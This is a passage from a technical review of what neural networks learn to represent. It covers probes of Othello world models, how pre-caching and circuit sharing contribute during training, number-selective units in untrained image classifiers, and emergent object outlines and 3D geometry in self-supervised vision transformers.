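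A probe might get many squares right even if the network had not tracked any colour changes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) took as its baseline the score from assuming that no disc had ever flipped. The linear probe's 99% accuracy closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network does encode the results of the flips.

To test whether the network used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, such as from white to black. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, 0.12 moves were wrong, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board features in seven other language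 models trained on Othello.

### Where the board is fragile

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a network tracks the whole board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet it almost always makes a legal move because columns are rarely full.

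They therefore used stricter tests on two of Li and colleagues' networks, one trained on tournament games and the other on random games. If two openings lead to the same board, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should find continuations that are legal on only one of them. They also replaced some of the network's moves with other legal moves and checked whether it could still finish the game legally.

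| Training games | Same continuations for the same board | Distinguishing continuations found | Legal games with 10% of moves replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Random | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The network trained on random games passed all three tests. The other network was trained on far fewer games, the roughly 140,000 that Li and colleagues collected from tournaments, and expert play covers a narrower range of positions than random play.

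A later test found weaknesses even after training on 20 million games. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a pretrained network on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled other positions, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. If the network organised games by their boards, its labels for two different boards should be unrelated. The transformer scored 0.625 for keeping boards apart when their legal moves differed, but only 0.458 when their legal moves were the same.

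In the same study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the full board. Even when the networks got squares wrong, the legal moves on the incorrect board often matched those on the real one. The researchers concluded that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out the next legal moves.

### How the three parts explain the board

Rofin and colleagues trained a smaller Othello network on random games. They classified each occupied square by whether flipping its disc would change the current legal moves. If it wouldn't, the disc's color is useless for predicting the next token, though it may matter a few moves later.

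To measure what produced each board feature, they first trained the network and fitted a linear probe for each square. Then they repeated the training exactly, with the same starting weights and the same order of games. At each step, they calculated

R = ½(w·r − w·r_final)²,

where w is the probe's direction, r is the current residual stream and r_final is the residual stream of the finished network. R measures how far the feature is from its final value. The *influence* of each part of the training signal is the amount by which it reduces R, added up over training. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

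| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning clearly helped only with squares that affected the legal moves. The network still learned to track the other squares, mostly through circuit sharing and to a lesser extent through pre-caching. This makes sense because a disc that doesn't affect the legal moves in one position does in many others, and the same weights track it in all of them.

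These results also help explain the fragility. The total influence was smaller for squares that did not affect the legal moves. Probes recovered those squares less accurately at every layer, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Boards with the same legal moves can differ in these squares, so a network would separate such boards less well. When Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching, training became unstable, and probes recovered the whole board much less accurately.

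The estimates come from one training run, cover only 16 central squares, and varied a lot with the stage of the game. They also don't explain why the network trained on tournament games failed. For that network, a square is useful if it affects what an expert would play, and Li and colleagues found that the network's predictions depended on many squares besides those that made a move legal. The small and narrow set of training games seems a more likely cause, but nobody has tested this by training on equal numbers of tournament and random games.

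Whether a network builds and uses a feature can depend on more than whether the feature helps predict the next move. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained identical transformers on standard Othello and three simpler variants. In one variant, a player can place a disc next to any of their own, and moves flip 0.27 discs on average, compared with 2.2 in standard Othello. Predicting legal moves in this variant still requires tracking the full board, and probes could decode the board well. But changing the activations along the probes' directions controlled the network's predictions much less well than in standard Othello. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that standard Othello puts more pressure on a network to compress the history of the game into a board, while simpler rules allow other methods.

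The board's effect on the output also depends on the layer. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that, in the last layer of game-playing networks, the gradient for reading the board was almost perpendicular to the gradient for predicting the next move, so the board representation in that layer seems to have little effect on the output. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because their most effective interventions began in the middle layers, where the network may still be using the board to compute its next move.

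### Blocking pre-caching in a story model

Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, to find out what pre-caching contributes to modeling ordinary language. Myopic training raised the average error from 2.53 to 3.29. This error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so the typical probability fell from about 8.0% to 3.7%.

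Probes recovered simple syntax (parts of speech and grammatical relations) about as well from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones. These features mostly came from direct learning, as one would expect, because recognising "little" as an adjective immediately helps a model predict that a noun is likely to come next.

The exception was a token's position in the full story, which the models had to infer from the content because they saw only 64-token extracts. In the middle two of the four layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did, and its influence appeared fairly suddenly during training.

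None of the features tested accounts for the large rise in error. One possible explanation is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. This would help the model predict repeated names and phrases. Like the harder majority task, an induction head needs one layer to prepare information for another, which myopic training discourages.

Pre-caching mattered much less in Wu and colleagues' experiment with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Myopic training on web passages raised the model's error only from 3.28 to 3.40, while preventing it from reading earlier tokens raised the error to 5.33, so the myopic model still made good use of earlier text. Wu and colleagues attribute this to *breadcrumbs*, features that help with the current prediction and happen to help with later ones too.

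It is unclear why the story models depended so much more on pre-caching. Their small size is unlikely to be the reason, because Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The different texts may have contributed. Rofin and colleagues also trained for only 1,000 steps, so the result may partly reflect the myopic models learning more slowly.

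### Features in Gemma 2

Repeating the training of a large model to measure influence would be too expensive. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead removed features from the finished model and measured how its predictions changed. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder and removed each one at the token where it was most active. If d₁ is the resulting change in the prediction of the next token, and d₂, d₃ and so on are the changes for the tokens after that, then

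Q = (d₂ + d₃ + …) / d₁.

A feature that changes the next prediction by 0.1 and later ones by 0.3 in total has a Q of 3. When the model is close to its finished state, Q approximates the ratio of pre-caching to direct learning.

Among 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. The feature with the highest Q, for class and method definitions in computer code, had almost no effect on the next token but affected later ones. A feature for the word "An" had a Q of 0.011, which is unsurprising, since "An" strongly constrains the next word. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. Language models described the features and sorted them into these groups, so some labels may be wrong.

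Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead, and found that the maps relied less on features with a high Q, which might have been expected to help most. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, that much of the information about later tokens in a model's activations comes from features that also help predict the next one.

Q describes only the finished model, so it would not show whether a feature formed because it helped with the next token and only later became useful mainly for other positions. Q also leaves out circuit sharing, which seems to have contributed most to the features for useless squares in Othello.

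### Image models and later training

The three-part explanation applies to transformers that predict a sequence one token at a time. An image classifier gives one answer per image, so it has no later predictions for pre-caching to help. Many image networks use the same weights at every location in an image, which could have an effect similar to circuit sharing, but Rofin and colleagues did not study this.

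The decomposition also assumes that the total error is the sum of the errors on individual tokens. This is true of pretraining, but many later training stages use reinforcement learning, which rewards a complete answer. Such a reward doesn't separate a token's immediate usefulness from its effect on the rest of the answer, so direct learning and pre-caching are no longer distinct in the same way.

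Influence also measures only what training changed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, probes on a network with random weights still classified about 74% of the Othello squares correctly, compared with 53% for always guessing "empty". None of the three parts of the training signal can explain that difference.

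## What a network can detect before any training

Information about an input can still be recovered after it passes through random weights, which is why probes could read part of the Othello board from an untrained network. Each unit computes a fixed function of the input, so its activation varies with many of the input's properties, some of which may interest researchers. The best-studied example is the number of dots in an image.

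### Number units in an object classifier

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They then ran it on 336 images of 1 to 30 dots. The images came in three styles, two of which kept constant properties such as the dots' total area. A unit in the last layer counted as number-selective if its activation varied significantly with the number of dots but not with the style.

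Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) responded most to one number of dots and less to numbers further away, much as some neurons in monkeys do. Nasr and colleagues trained a small readout on these units to judge whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (2018) recounts how Stoianov and Zorzi obtained number sensitivity without number labels, from a network that only learned to model its input images. Nasr and colleagues later showed that it also appears in a network trained for a different task.

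In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the test on the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8% of the units qualified as number-selective. They also used more test images for each combination of number and style than the seven Nasr and colleagues had used. With 20 images, the share of number-selective units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. They concluded that the network had no number sense.

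That conclusion goes too far. If activations had nothing to do with number, only about 1% of units, or roughly 370, would have passed by chance. The problem is the requirement that style have no significant effect. Tests on small samples often miss real effects, so units that respond to both number and style can pass with few images and fail with more. The result therefore shows that hardly any unit responded to number alone, but the units together could still carry information about it. Units can pass with more images if the network is trained on number. When Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to name the number of dots, about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination.

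### How random weights produce number tuning

In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Kim, Jang and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, studied an untrained version of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. Each of these layers slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. They traced number tuning, in which a unit responds most strongly to a particular number of dots, to units in earlier layers whose responses rise or fall steadily as dots are added. Random connections then combine these responses.

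A simplified account shows how random filters can respond to the number of dots in an image. Image networks usually subtract the average brightness first, so white pixels become positive numbers and black pixels negative ones. A filter whose weights happen to be mostly positive responds to white dots, and its total response rises with their number. A filter with mostly negative weights responds to the black background, and its total response falls as dots cover more of that background. Pooling, which keeps only the highest response in each small patch, makes the rising total level off, because a second dot in the same patch adds little.

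Suppose a later unit gives the rising response a weight of 2 and the falling one a weight of 1, while other inputs subtract a constant 30:

| Dots | Rising response | Falling response | Later unit, with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The later unit responds most to ten dots, although nobody chose the weights for that purpose. With thousands of random combinations, some units will respond most to other numbers of dots.

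Some cues of this kind remain even when the total area of the dots is kept constant. If four times as many dots share the same area, the total length of their outlines doubles, so the output of a filter that responds to edges still varies with number. If the dots keep their size instead, the total outline quadruples, so the filter would respond to both number and style, which fits Zhang and Wu's result.

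Trained networks may not rely on the same mechanism. In Nasr and colleagues' network, at most 2.3% of the units in each of the last three layers had activity that rose or fell steadily as the number of items increased. Removing all of these units lowered accuracy only from 81% to 77%. The network may rely on such units in earlier layers, or training may have produced number tuning in another way.

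Random networks also pick up properties other than number. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023) found units in untrained networks that responded selectively to the proportion between two sets of dots, or to the difference between them. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* cites a similar finding for faces.

### When number and proportion conflict

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 untrained AlexNets with 20 trained to classify photographs. The untrained networks had slightly more number-selective units (7.7%) than the trained ones (5.7%), but the trained networks' units were more sharply tuned. A linear classifier that used these units to decide which of two images had more dots was about as accurate on untrained networks (84.5%) as on trained ones (85.4%).

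Trained networks did outperform untrained ones on a harder test. Each image contained black and white dots, and the classifier had to pick the image with the higher proportion of white dots. In some pairs, that image had fewer white dots than the other. For example, four white dots out of six is a higher proportion than ten out of twenty. Young children find such pairs hard but improve with age. On these pairs, accuracy was 49.9% for untrained networks and 60.6% for trained ones.

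The untrained activations appear to have contained some information about proportion, despite the 49.9% accuracy on conflicting pairs. When Cho and colleagues fitted a probe to sort single images into seven levels of proportion, it was right 69.2% of the time before training and 82.9% after. A classifier that used only the count of white dots would get every conflicting pair wrong, so a score near 50% suggests that count and proportion influenced the classifier about equally. When the two cues agreed, accuracy was 76.9% before training and 78.9% after.

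Cho and colleagues repeated the tests on eleven other architectures, and the results show how unusual AlexNet is. The table gives some of the results before and after training. AlexNet's scores on the first test are higher than those given earlier because this version used two-coloured dots and all the activations.

| Architecture | More dots | Higher proportion, conflicting count |
|---|---|---|
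| AlexNet | 93.2% → 95.8% | 49.9% → 60.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 97.4% → 96.8% | 55.0% → 78.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.8% → 98.4% | 61.9% → 95.0% |
| Swin-T | 86.5% → 96.4% | 60.6% → 86.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.9% → 96.0% | 37.5% → 92.5% |

Random weights are nearly enough for comparing numbers of dots in some architectures but not in others. On the conflicting pairs, the untrained ViT-B/16 did about as well as the trained AlexNet. Most of these rows are based on a single network and only 160 conflicting pairs, so differences of a few points mean little. Cho and colleagues also took activations from the last convolutional layer in AlexNet but from near the output in the other architectures, which may explain some of the variation.

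### The angle between two quantities and the overlap of responses

To explain the gain under conflict, Cho and colleagues measured how the activations were arranged. For each number of dots, they averaged the activations over all proportions, then found the directions along which these averages varied most. These directions span the number subspace. They found the proportion subspace the same way, by averaging over all numbers of dots for each proportion.

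Their first measure is the *principal angle*, the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other:

θ = arccos σ_max(V_Nᵀ V_P).

The columns of each matrix, V_N and V_P, are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span one of the two subspaces. σ_max is the largest singular value, which here equals the largest cosine between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The angle is 0° if the subspaces share a direction and 90° if they are perpendicular.

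In AlexNet, the number subspace has one dimension, so a readout that excludes the proportion subspace keeps a fraction sin θ of the number signal, where θ is the angle between the two subspaces. Training raised θ from 5.8° to 31.6°, which increased this fraction from about 10% to 52%, although number and proportion still shared much of their direction.

The second measure, *overlap*, takes account of how much activations vary between images with the same number and proportion. Cho and colleagues treated the activations for each combination as a bell-shaped cloud and compared every pair of clouds. For two clouds in one dimension with the same spread s and centres a distance d apart, the overlap is

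exp(−d² / 8s²).

Overlap is 1 if the clouds coincide, 0.61 if their centres are two spreads apart and 0.14 if they are four spreads apart. In AlexNet, the average overlap across all pairs fell from 0.282 to 0.083 with training. The angle rose and overlap fell in all twelve architectures, although in UniCL Swin-T the angle rose only from 18.1° to 18.8°.

### Changing one measure at a time

Training changes the angle and overlap together, so Cho and colleagues edited the activations of the twelve trained networks to separate the effects of the two. To change the angle, they smoothly deformed the space spanned by the two subspaces, shifting the angle by up to 15° in either direction while keeping overlap nearly constant. To change overlap, they shrank or stretched each cloud around its centre by factors from 0.25 to 4, which kept the angle the same because the centres didn't move.

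After each edit, they fitted new linear probes for number and proportion and measured the probes' accuracy. They then removed one quantity's subspace and, without refitting the other quantity's probe, measured how much its error rose. They called this rise *damage*.

A larger angle reduced the damage but hardly affected accuracy, while more overlap increased the damage and lowered accuracy. Probes can therefore be equally accurate in two networks even though number and proportion are more entangled in one of them.

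These results partly follow from the geometry. Removing one direction also removes much of any other that is nearly parallel to it, and wider clouds are harder to tell apart. The edits do show that the effects are large enough to matter in real activations. But Cho and colleagues did not pass the edited activations through the rest of the network, so the experiment tests what a probe can recover, not what the network uses to classify photographs. In the unedited AlexNet, training reduced the damage to number from 3.22 to 1.97 dots but slightly increased the damage to proportion, from 0.26 to 0.34 of a level.

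### Training without labels or photographs

Networks could separate the quantities without learning from object labels. Cho and colleagues trained other AlexNets with SimCLR, a label-free method that rewards similar activations for two altered copies of the same image and different activations for different images. They used it on photographs and on several kinds of synthetic images. They also trained networks on photographs with shuffled labels. The last two columns show accuracy at choosing the higher proportion.

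| Training | Angle | Overlap | White count agrees | White count conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.282 | 76.9% | 49.9% |
| Photographs, correct labels | 31.6° | 0.083 | 78.9% | 60.6% |
| Photographs, shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.565 | 54.6% | 59.3% |
| Photographs, no labels | 46.8° | 0.065 | 82.8% | 61.6% |
| Random noise, no labels | 1.6° | 0.561 | 52.3% | 72.5% |
| Striped gratings, no labels | 35.5° | 0.211 | 70.5% | 65.9% |
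| Computer-generated patterns, no labels | 58.3° | 0.052 | 82.9% | 59.6% |

The computer-generated patterns, which contain varied geometric shapes, separated number and proportion more than photographs did. Cho and colleagues conclude that structured images are enough to produce this separation. They do not identify which kind of structure matters, although separation was generally greater with synthetic images that were statistically closer to photographs.

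The networks trained on noise had the highest accuracy under conflict, 72.5%, but nearly the worst geometry. They were close to chance when the cues agreed, and probes on them predicted number and proportion no better than always guessing the middle value, so their accuracy under conflict reflects a bias that happens to suit the conflicting pairs. Accuracy under conflict may also mislead for networks trained on shuffled labels, which scored almost the same as those trained on correct labels. The scores for untrained and trained networks, 49.9% and 60.6%, are more informative because both had high and similar accuracy when the cues agreed.

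### Untrained networks and human vision

Dots on a plain background are a narrow test. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared networks on 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. The networks were 162 vision models, all but one of them trained, and random-weight versions of the models' 79 distinct architectures. For each network, the researchers measured how similar its activations were for every pair of photographs and summarised these similarities in 50 dimensions, such as one on which pictures of food score highly.

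They used these dimensions to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, and how strongly sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques would respond. This region is important for recognising objects.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human choices predicted | 0.438 | 0.352 | 0.333 |
| Correlation with responses in macaque cortex | 0.355 | 0.162 | 0 |

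The untrained networks' margin over chance in predicting human choices was less than a fifth of the trained networks' margin, but their correlation with the cortex was nearly half as high. The methods may explain part of this difference. Mahner and colleagues used the cortical recordings to fit a regression, which could select and reweight the useful parts of random features, but they predicted human choices directly from the similarities, without fitting.

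They also measured how well the dimensions matched between networks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Untrained networks scored 0.223 compared with one another, so they share some structure that comes from the images and from processing them in similar ways. Compared with trained networks, they scored only 0.047, hardly more than the 0.030 for random noise. Training mostly replaces or adds to the structure that untrained networks share.

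### What an untrained baseline can refute

If an untrained network is sensitive to a property, that sensitivity does not require training. Number-selective units in untrained networks therefore refute the idea that networks gain such units by learning to recognise objects. Untrained AlexNet scored 84.5% at comparing dots, so training cannot account for most of its ability on that task.

A trained network that scores the same as its untrained baseline may have kept the original features, or it may have lost them and formed new ones. Training can destroy what random weights provide. For example, training on shuffled labels cut the accuracy of the seven-level proportion probe from 69.2% to 23.9%. Testing the network at intervals during training could help show which happened.

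The baseline also includes some training, because researchers use labelled examples to fit a classifier to the untrained network's activations. In Cho and colleagues' comparisons of two-coloured images, each classifier learned from 800 labelled pairs how to turn the network's random features into an answer. An accuracy of 84.5% therefore shows that a classifier can easily learn number from these activations, but the untrained network cannot report number by itself.

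The choice of random weights matters too. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), an early version of the KAIST work, Jang, Kim and colleagues shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. Shuffling destroys the patterns in the filters but keeps the mix of large, small, positive and negative weights that training produced. If number units appear after shuffling, they don't need trained filters, but they may still depend on that mix. Cho and colleagues drew new random weights instead and still found number units, so the mix produced by training is not essential for dots.

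A baseline's result applies only to the kind of images it was tested on. The total length of edges is a good guide to the number of dots on a plain background, but a poor guide to the number of apples on a patterned tablecloth.

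## Object outlines, depth and space in models trained on plain images and video

Objects in photographs often share colours and textures with the background, which makes them harder to pick out than dots on a plain one. Networks trained on unlabelled images still learn to separate many objects from their surroundings, and some also encode depth or camera movement.

### Matching two views of one image

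In *self-distillation*, a network called the student learns to reproduce the output of a teacher, which is a slowly changing copy of the student. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced a version called DINO. It processes each photograph as follows:

1. Cut several crops from the photograph and distort their colours. Two large crops typically cover more than half of it each, and the small ones cover less than half.
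2. Run every crop through the student, but only the large crops through the teacher. Each network turns a crop into probabilities over a long list of categories that nobody has defined.
3. Compare the teacher's probabilities p for a large crop with the student's probabilities q for a different crop, using the error −Σ p log q. Adjust the student's weights to lower this error.
4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's. At the start of training, each step closes 0.4% of the gap.

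Suppose there are three categories. The teacher's output for most of a dog is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the student's output for a crop of one ear is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The error is 0.97, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.64 if the student's output matched the teacher's.

Both networks could reach a low error by giving the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's output, which stops one category from dominating, and by sharpening the teacher's probabilities, which stops them from becoming equal. The output became constant when either step was missing.

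This objective contains no outlines, but it plausibly rewards the network for finding objects. To match the output for the whole dog, the student's output for the ear has to depend on something the two crops share, such as the kind of animal. Patches of the dog are a better guide to this than patches of grass, which appear in many different photographs. Caron and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They found that leaving out the small crops lowered nearest-neighbour classification accuracy from 72.8% to 67.9%, but did not report the effect on outlines.

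DINO's main network is a *vision transformer*, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. An extra token, the *class token*, gathers information from the patches and produces the output. Its attention weights show which patches it takes information from. Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together received 60% of this weight and compared them with human-drawn outlines. The overlap, scored much as in Network Dissection, was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for the same architecture trained on category labels, and 22.0% for a random baseline.

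Caron and colleagues also used DINO's patch activations to follow objects through videos, by matching each patch to its nearest neighbours in the previous frame. DINO had trained only on still images, but it scored 69.9 on this task, compared with 66.0 for a network trained on labels. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) reports that DINO's activations also match corresponding regions in two views of an image, although DINO's objective compares only whole crops.

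Later work suggests that the outlines are less specific to DINO. *Teaching Matters* (2022) measured them at every layer of several vision transformers. MAE and BEiT, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, produced outlines about as good as DINO's, so a model can learn them without matching two views. Networks trained on labels or captions did much worse in their later layers, but the gap was smaller in the early and middle ones. The comparison between 45.9% and 27.3% used only the last layer, so it partly reflects which layers contain information about objects, not just how much the network has.

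### Better image features, worse local features

A network can also lose such features if training continues. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained a much larger network, with 6.7 billion parameters, for a million steps. Its objective combined DINO's comparison of crops with a second task, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for each patch hidden from the student.

The network's accuracy at classifying whole images rose throughout training. But linear probes that labelled each part of an image by object were most accurate after about 200,000 steps, and their accuracy then fell below its early level. At 200,000 steps, the patches most similar to a given patch formed a smooth region around it. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches were also similar to it. Patches had also become more similar to the class token, so their activations contained less information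 about their own part of the image.

Siméoni and colleagues repaired this with *Gram anchoring*, which preserves the similarities between patches. Let X hold the activations for the patches of an image, one patch per row, with each row scaled to length 1. Multiplying X by its transpose gives the similarity of every pair of patches. If G holds the activations of an earlier version of the network, the new term in the objective is

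‖XXᵀ − GGᵀ‖².

For two patches with activations (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6. Rotating both vectors by 90° gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), whose similarity is still 0.6, so the new term stays at zero. If the similarity rises to 0.9, the term becomes 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. The network can therefore keep changing its activations without increasing the term, as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

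Siméoni and colleagues added this term only after the million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. The table shows the results with a reference network from step 200,000.

| Training | Image classification | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchoring | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Anchoring | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Anchoring, with sharper images for the reference network | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |

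The decline is more worrying because the objective already included a task for patches. That task rewards agreement with the teacher, but the teacher is updated from the student, so their patch activations can deteriorate together. Siméoni and colleagues concluded that the whole-image part of the objective increasingly dominated. Anyone choosing a version of the network by classification accuracy would have picked one with poor local features. Developers who depend on a feature that the objective does not protect need to test that feature in the exact version they plan to use.

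Protecting one local property doesn't necessarily protect others. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested Gram anchoring with a DINO network as the reference. In a medium-sized vision transformer, it greatly improved patch matching across views but had mixed effects on how well probes recovered the patches' appearance. In a larger one, it improved appearance recovery in deep layers but did not consistently improve matching. Gram anchoring constrains similarities within a single view, so it does not guarantee better matching between views.

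### Can a decoder find the geometry, or is it already laid out?

Outlines are two-dimensional, but images also contain information about the three-dimensional space in which they were taken. A powerful decoder can often recover this information from a network's activations but, like a probe with hidden layers, may compute much of it itself. *Emergent Multi-View Geometry Through Self-Distillation* (Nordström, Loiseau et al., 2026) estimated camera positions from DINOv3's activations. With small output layers, the estimates scored 9.4 on indoor scenes. Adding a trained transformer between DINOv3 and these layers raised the score to 22.0. DINOv3 itself was unchanged, so the difference came from the decoder.

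Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *SeeSE3*, asked for something stricter. If activations are organised like space, a step to the right should change them in the same way wherever the camera starts. The movement of a camera has six components, three for the change in position and three for the rotation. Chen and colleagues took two frames of a motionless scene, with activations z₁ and z₂, and tested whether one matrix W could predict the movement ΔP from the difference:

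ΔP ≈ W(z₂ − z₁).

It could not. R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average, was −0.28 for DINOv2, −0.26 for its successor, DINOv3, and −5.29 for raw pixels. The best result among the main models was 0.09, from a network trained on video.

Chen and colleagues then passed the activations for each frame through a small network, the *adapter*, before taking the difference. The adapter processes one frame at a time, so it cannot compare the two images. With the adapter, DINOv2 reached an average R² of about 0.65 across three rooms, while raw pixels stayed well below zero. DINOv2's activations therefore contained the information about movement, but along curves that the adapter had to straighten.

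The results from the three rooms were unusually good. Across 707 rooms in the same collection, R² was positive in 31% and above 0.3 in only 3%. DUSt3R, a network trained explicitly on three-dimensional data, exceeded 0.3 in only 6% of the rooms, so some of the difficulty comes from the scenes and the adapter.

These adapters also trained on other frames from the room they were tested in, so they could learn that a particular sofa stands by a particular wall. They could then estimate movement between two frames that shared no visible surfaces, as DINOv2's adapter did in one scene with an R² of 0.71. New rooms are a harder test. With adapters trained on 553 rooms, R² for rotation was positive in 53–55% of 62 unfamiliar rooms, compared with roughly 30–35% after training on 25 rooms. Predictions of the change in position were worse.

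That difference has a geometric explanation. When a camera turns, how far each point shifts in the image does not depend on its distance from the camera, but when the camera moves sideways, nearby points shift more than distant ones, so the network has to take depth into account. The distance the camera moved is even harder to determine, because a room twice as large, with a camera that moves twice as far, produces identical images. A network can distinguish the two only by using how large things usually are.

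Chen and colleagues also trained 16 versions of DINOv2 from scratch on a single video of a walking tour. The similarity between activations for nearby camera positions was about the same in most versions, but the adapter's R² varied from 0.08 to 0.47. Even among four runs with identical settings, R² ranged from 0.08 to 0.35. The standard DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, reached 0.61. Varied data may help because it contains more evidence about the usual sizes of objects.

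### Several views of the same scene

Nordström and colleagues extended self-distillation from crops of one image to several images of one scene. In their model, Poincar3, a student network receives 2 to 24 frames with some patches hidden, and a teacher network receives the same frames complete, plus up to 12 more. The student has to match the teacher's output for whole frames and for the hidden patches, which is easier if it can find the same surface in another frame. The training objective uses no depth, camera positions or matching points.

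The finished model matched patches across eight views without further training. On indoor scenes, matches based on its attention weights were within 25 pixels of the correct location 83.7% of the time, compared with 56.8% for matches based on DINOv3's activations and 68.7% for the best comparison model trained with 3D labels.

In a smaller experiment with a fixed computing budget, adding the whole-frame part of the objective raised accuracy from 55.7% to 66.7%, and giving the teacher extra frames raised it to 70.2%. Training the model to reconstruct the hidden pixels instead gave 54.5%. DINOv3's local features had deteriorated during training. Nordström and colleagues did not see this in Poincar3, but it is about a tenth of DINOv3's size and trained for fewer steps.

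The activations were not laid out much like space, even though the matching was excellent. Nordström and colleagues rebuilt Chen and colleagues' adapter and tested it on 20 scenes from another collection. The average R² was 0.098 for Poincar3 and 0.046 for DINOv3. When Poincar3 received one frame at a time, its average fell to 0.053, so most of its small advantage depended on receiving other views.

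The two tests used different activations, which may explain part of the contrast. Matching used the patches, while the adapter received one summary vector per frame. In *SpaRRTa*, Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether one object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another in realistic computer-generated scenes. They found that the spatial information was mainly in the patches and that averaging them into a summary obscured much of it. A low R² for a summary vector therefore does not show that a network lacks the geometry. Networks trained without labels did better than those trained on labels or captions, but even the best had difficulty judging positions from the viewpoint of a person standing in the scene.

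### What motion contributes

The parts of an object usually move together, which gives video a cue that single photographs lack. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The network received one frame and 10% of the patches of another frame, taken a fraction of a second later, and had to predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the patches from the second mainly add information about movement.

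Aw and colleagues find objects by altering the input to the trained network. To outline a cup, they place a patch of the cup slightly to the right in the second frame. If the network predicts that the rest of the cup moves too while the table stays still, the pixels predicted to move give the outline. To estimate depth, they give the network images from a left and a right camera and measure how far each point shifts between them, since nearer points shift more.

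The network was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. Its object outlines were about as good as those of some systems trained on human-drawn outlines, but slightly worse than those of SAM 2, a leading segmentation system. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks.

The method changes the input and observes the prediction, so it provides evidence that the network's output depends on which pixels belong together. But the researchers supplied the rule that pixels moving together form an object. Aw and colleagues tested how much of the performance came from the training and how much from this way of reading out the answer. In one test, they changed the training to hide equal shares of both frames. In another, they replaced the readout with simple matching of activations. Each change lowered performance on every task. With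 simple matching, the original network did better than DINOv3 at tracking movement and judging depth, but worse at outlining objects.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion*, used motion to define the training objective. They ran an existing motion estimator on 7,163 hours of video and grouped neighbouring pixels that moved alike. They then trained a network on single frames to give similar activations to pixels in the same group and different activations to pixels in different groups. The groups served as labels, even though no person made them, so the resulting sensitivity to separate objects is not emergent in the sense used here.

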